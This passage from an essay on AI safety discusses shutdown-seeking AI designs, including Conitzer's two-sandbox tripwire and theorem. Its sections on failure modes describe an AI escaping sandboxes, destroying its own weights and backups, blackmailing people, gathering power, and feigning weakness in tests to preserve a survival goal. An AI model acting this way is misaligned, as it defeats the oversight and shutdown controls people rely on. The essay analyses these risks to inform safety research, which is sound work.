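Goldstein and Pamela Robinson turn the idea into a way of getting useful work from an AI. Its only final goal is to be shut down, but its makers put it in an "unfriendly environment", which ideally prevents shutdown until the AI develops a dangerous ability. If they are worried about hacking, for example, they could lock the shutdown button in a safe with cryptographic codes and offer access in exchange for completed tasks. The AI would do the tasks unless it could break the codes, in which case it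 would open the safe and switch itself off.

Goldstein and Robinson argue that shutdown is easier to define than human flourishing, and that developers could train an AI to seek shutdown by rewarding it whenever it presses a button. They also see less risk of what they call entrenchment. An AI that wants to make at least 1,000 paperclips can never be certain it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them and making spares, using ever more resources. An AI that has shut down can't take further precautions, though it might still take some beforehand.

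### Conitzer's two sandboxes

Conitzer works out the proposal in more detail. He describes it as a tripwire that the AI wants to succeed, and suggests this arrangement:

1. The AI works in an inner sandbox and communicates with people through a narrow channel, such as text messages.
2. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, so that any ability approaching a dangerous level is enough to get out.
3. Just outside it is a simple, fast and reliable button that shuts the AI down.
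4. An outer sandbox surrounds all of this, and developers make it as difficult and slow to break out of as they can.
5. Developers tell the AI about the button and make pressing it the AI's main goal. Helping people is its second goal, in case it fails at the first.

Each dangerous ability needs its own route to shutdown. For manipulation, the developers could set puzzles about what other people believe and want, and open the inner sandbox to an AI that solves them. The puzzles should be easier than manipulating the people the AI talks to. For internet access, they could create a public web page and shut the AI down after a single visit, so an AI that gained free access to the web could end its run at once.

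Conitzer says the page could "perhaps" also catch manipulation, because an AI able to talk people into dangerous acts could probably talk one of them into opening a link. The developers would have to keep the page's address hard to guess, or a search engine's crawler could open it and end the run by accident.

### The theorem and its four assumptions

Conitzer describes each AI by a list of scores, one for each relevant ability, which he calls a capabilities vector. Suppose the only abilities are hacking and persuasion, and an AI with scores *c* = (80, 60) would be dangerous. His informal theorem assumes that for every dangerous *c*, there is a vector *a* with lower scores throughout, say (50, 40), such that:

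- (a) an AI with the scores in *a*, or any higher scores, can get out of the inner sandbox;
- (b) people will at some point try an AI with scores *b* between the two, say (65, 50), and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one;
- (c) this AI will immediately leave the inner sandbox and press the button;
- (d) people will then stop creating stronger AIs.

If all of this is true, people will never create a dangerous AI. If they did create one, with scores *c*, then by (b) they must have tried an AI with scores *b* first. By (a), that AI could get out of the inner sandbox, and by (c), it did so and pressed the button. By (d), people then stopped, so they never created the AI with scores *c*, a contradiction.

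The reasoning is valid, but the conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Conitzer calls them rather strong and offers the theorem mainly to show how much has to go right.

Assumption (a) fails if developers overlook a dangerous ability. An AI that knew a lot about pathogens but was poor at hacking and persuasion could give deadly advice from inside the inner sandbox. Developers could add biology problems whose solutions open the sandbox, but they would have to think of this in advance. They would also have to choose how hard to make the problems, much as they choose the trip level for an ability tripwire.

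A sudden jump in ability would break assumption (b). If getting out takes half the level of ability that is dangerous, a model more than twice as able as its predecessor could skip the range between those two levels. A company that trains several models at once might also start a stronger one before it finishes evaluating the first.

Assumption (c) is that the AI will go straight to the button, but it might take precautions first, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face instead of submitting their flags. Conitzer also considers an AI that helps other AIs shut down before it presses its own button. Some theories of rational choice would recommend this, because the AI's decision to help is evidence that similar AIs will help it. He admits this may seem fanciful, but he doesn't think people can predict how a very capable AI would reason.

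Assumption (d) could fail because people may respond to a shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox and trying again. If a system can first leave the sandbox at half the dangerous level of capability, and people make it 10% harder to leave after each shutdown, the eighth increase takes it past the dangerous level. The assumption also has to hold for every developer, including those who never used Conitzer's design. A shutdown would give careful developers a clear signal to stop, but their competitors would have no reason to do the same.

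### Destructive exits

An AI that wants to be off may not care how it is shut down, and could blow up the building it runs in. Goldstein and Robinson add that an AI that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy the whole world to make sure none survived. Conitzer therefore wants the button to be the easiest way for the AI to shut down, and he suggests defining its goal as shutting down by pressing the button. An AI with the goal of only pressing the button might disconnect it and keep pressing it, while any method of shutting down would satisfy the goal of only being off.

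This seems a good answer as long as the button works. If the button fails, a capable AI is already out of the inner sandbox and has a strong reason to look for another way to end its run. Conitzer acknowledges that such an AI might gather power until it could shut itself down. Faults in this button are therefore more dangerous than faults in an ordinary off-switch, and developers should test the button at least as often.

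The possibility of a restart also causes problems. Goldstein and Robinson suggest that an AI seeking a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to stop anyone disabling it permanently. They expect fewer such problems if the AI wants a permanent shutdown. But developers will often want to run a repaired version of the same model. An AI that saw this as undoing its shutdown would have a reason to destroy its own weights, and every backup it could reach, before shutting down.

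### Blackmail

An AI that can't reach the button might frighten people into pressing it. Soares and colleagues consider this potentially very dangerous. Goldstein and Robinson see it as a sign that developers have designed the environment badly, and argue that the developers can shut the AI down, correct the mistake and try again. They also propose a slow shutdown, in which developers reduce the AI's computing power until it can barely run and can't continue its threats. For example, if honest work would get the AI switched off in ten days and threats would get it switched off today, it would threaten people. If threats instead led to 30 days at very low power before it was switched off, it would do better to work.

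Developers may find it hard to keep to this policy. Someone facing a serious threat will want to switch the AI off immediately, which is what the AI wants. The AI might also do the damage before its computing power falls.

Ordinary tripwires have the same drawback when they guard a shutdown-seeking AI. A behaviour tripwire that cuts the power after a forbidden act would reward the AI for committing it. A honeypot is safer, because the AI can get shut down by taking harmless bait. Developers who use tripwires on such an AI should make sure that the easiest way to trigger any of them does no damage.

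### Wasted effort and dependence

An AI that badly wants to shut down might spend all its time looking for a way to do so. Conitzer thinks this could well happen if someone simply gave the instructions to a current language model, but that developers could set incentives so that a rational AI soon stops looking. One way is to use negative rewards, as in Martin and colleagues' model.

Suppose the AI loses 2 points for every hour it stays on, gains 1 point for every hour of useful work, and expects the run to last another 1,000 hours. Shutting down now would spare it a net loss of 1,000 points, while an hour spent trying to escape means missing 1 point from work. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if the chance of success in the next hour is above about 1 in 1,000. Say the AI starts out 50% confident that it is able to escape, and that if it is able, each hour of trying has a 90% chance of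 success. After three failed hours, the chance of success in the fourth is about 0.09%, so it gives up and works. If it could escape, it would do so at once, because it loses a point overall even in an hour of useful work. But if developers gave shutdown absolute priority over work, no amount of work could outweigh even a tiny chance of escape, and the AI would never stop trying.

The AI might also find a way out after years of good service, when people depend on it. They could go back to an older model, unless the way out came from a widely published discovery that the older model could also use. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

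Either problem could put companies off. Goldstein and Robinson call the usefulness that developers give up for safety a "safety tax". They suggest avoiding it by using shutdown-seeking AIs to test the development process, then giving other goals to the AIs that people use. Those AIs would no longer have the tripwire, which seems a serious drawback, since they are the ones with access to the outside world. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* argues that the size and source of shutdown resistance help determine whether such a tax is worthwhile.

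### Goals that training gets wrong

All of these designs assume that developers can give an AI the goal they intend. In practice, developers train the AI, and it may learn a slightly different goal. Goldstein and Robinson mention an AI that comes to value the button itself and disables the shutdown so that it can keep pressing it. Another might try to shut down as many times as possible, which would require somebody or something to keep switching it back on.

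*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes a subtler failure. An AI that is learning to shut down will find steps towards shutdown useful, and may come to value those steps for themselves. It then has a reason to stay on and keep taking them. Conitzer cites an experiment by Burda and colleagues that also produced self-preservation nobody had asked for. They rewarded game-playing agents for curiosity. Death only sent the agents back to the start of the game, but they learned to avoid it because the start had become too familiar to be interesting.

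The AI may also build other systems to help it. Goldstein and Robinson expect it to make them shutdown-seeking too, because an unsafe helper would pose the same risks to it as to people. I find this unconvincing. An AI that cares only about its own shutdown has little reason to worry about what its helpers do afterwards, so it might neglect their off-switches just as the indifferent AI neglected the machines on the building site.

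Goldstein and Robinson concede that their proposal doesn't solve the treacherous turn. If training accidentally produced an AI that wanted to survive, it could press the shutdown button in tests, where doing so might end only one session, and not press it when the shutdown was real. Its makers might then conclude that the AI was still too weak to reach the button.

Neither their paper nor Conitzer's reports an experiment. The tests by Biyani and colleagues measured whether models obey a request to stop, not whether they would seek a shutdown. Researchers could begin with harmless puzzles instead of dangerous abilities and use models they know can solve them. They could then measure how often a model presses the button, how long it waits, and what else it does first. If a model reliably solved the puzzles as ordinary work, but not when solving them led to the button, that would be evidence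 that training had given it some other goal.
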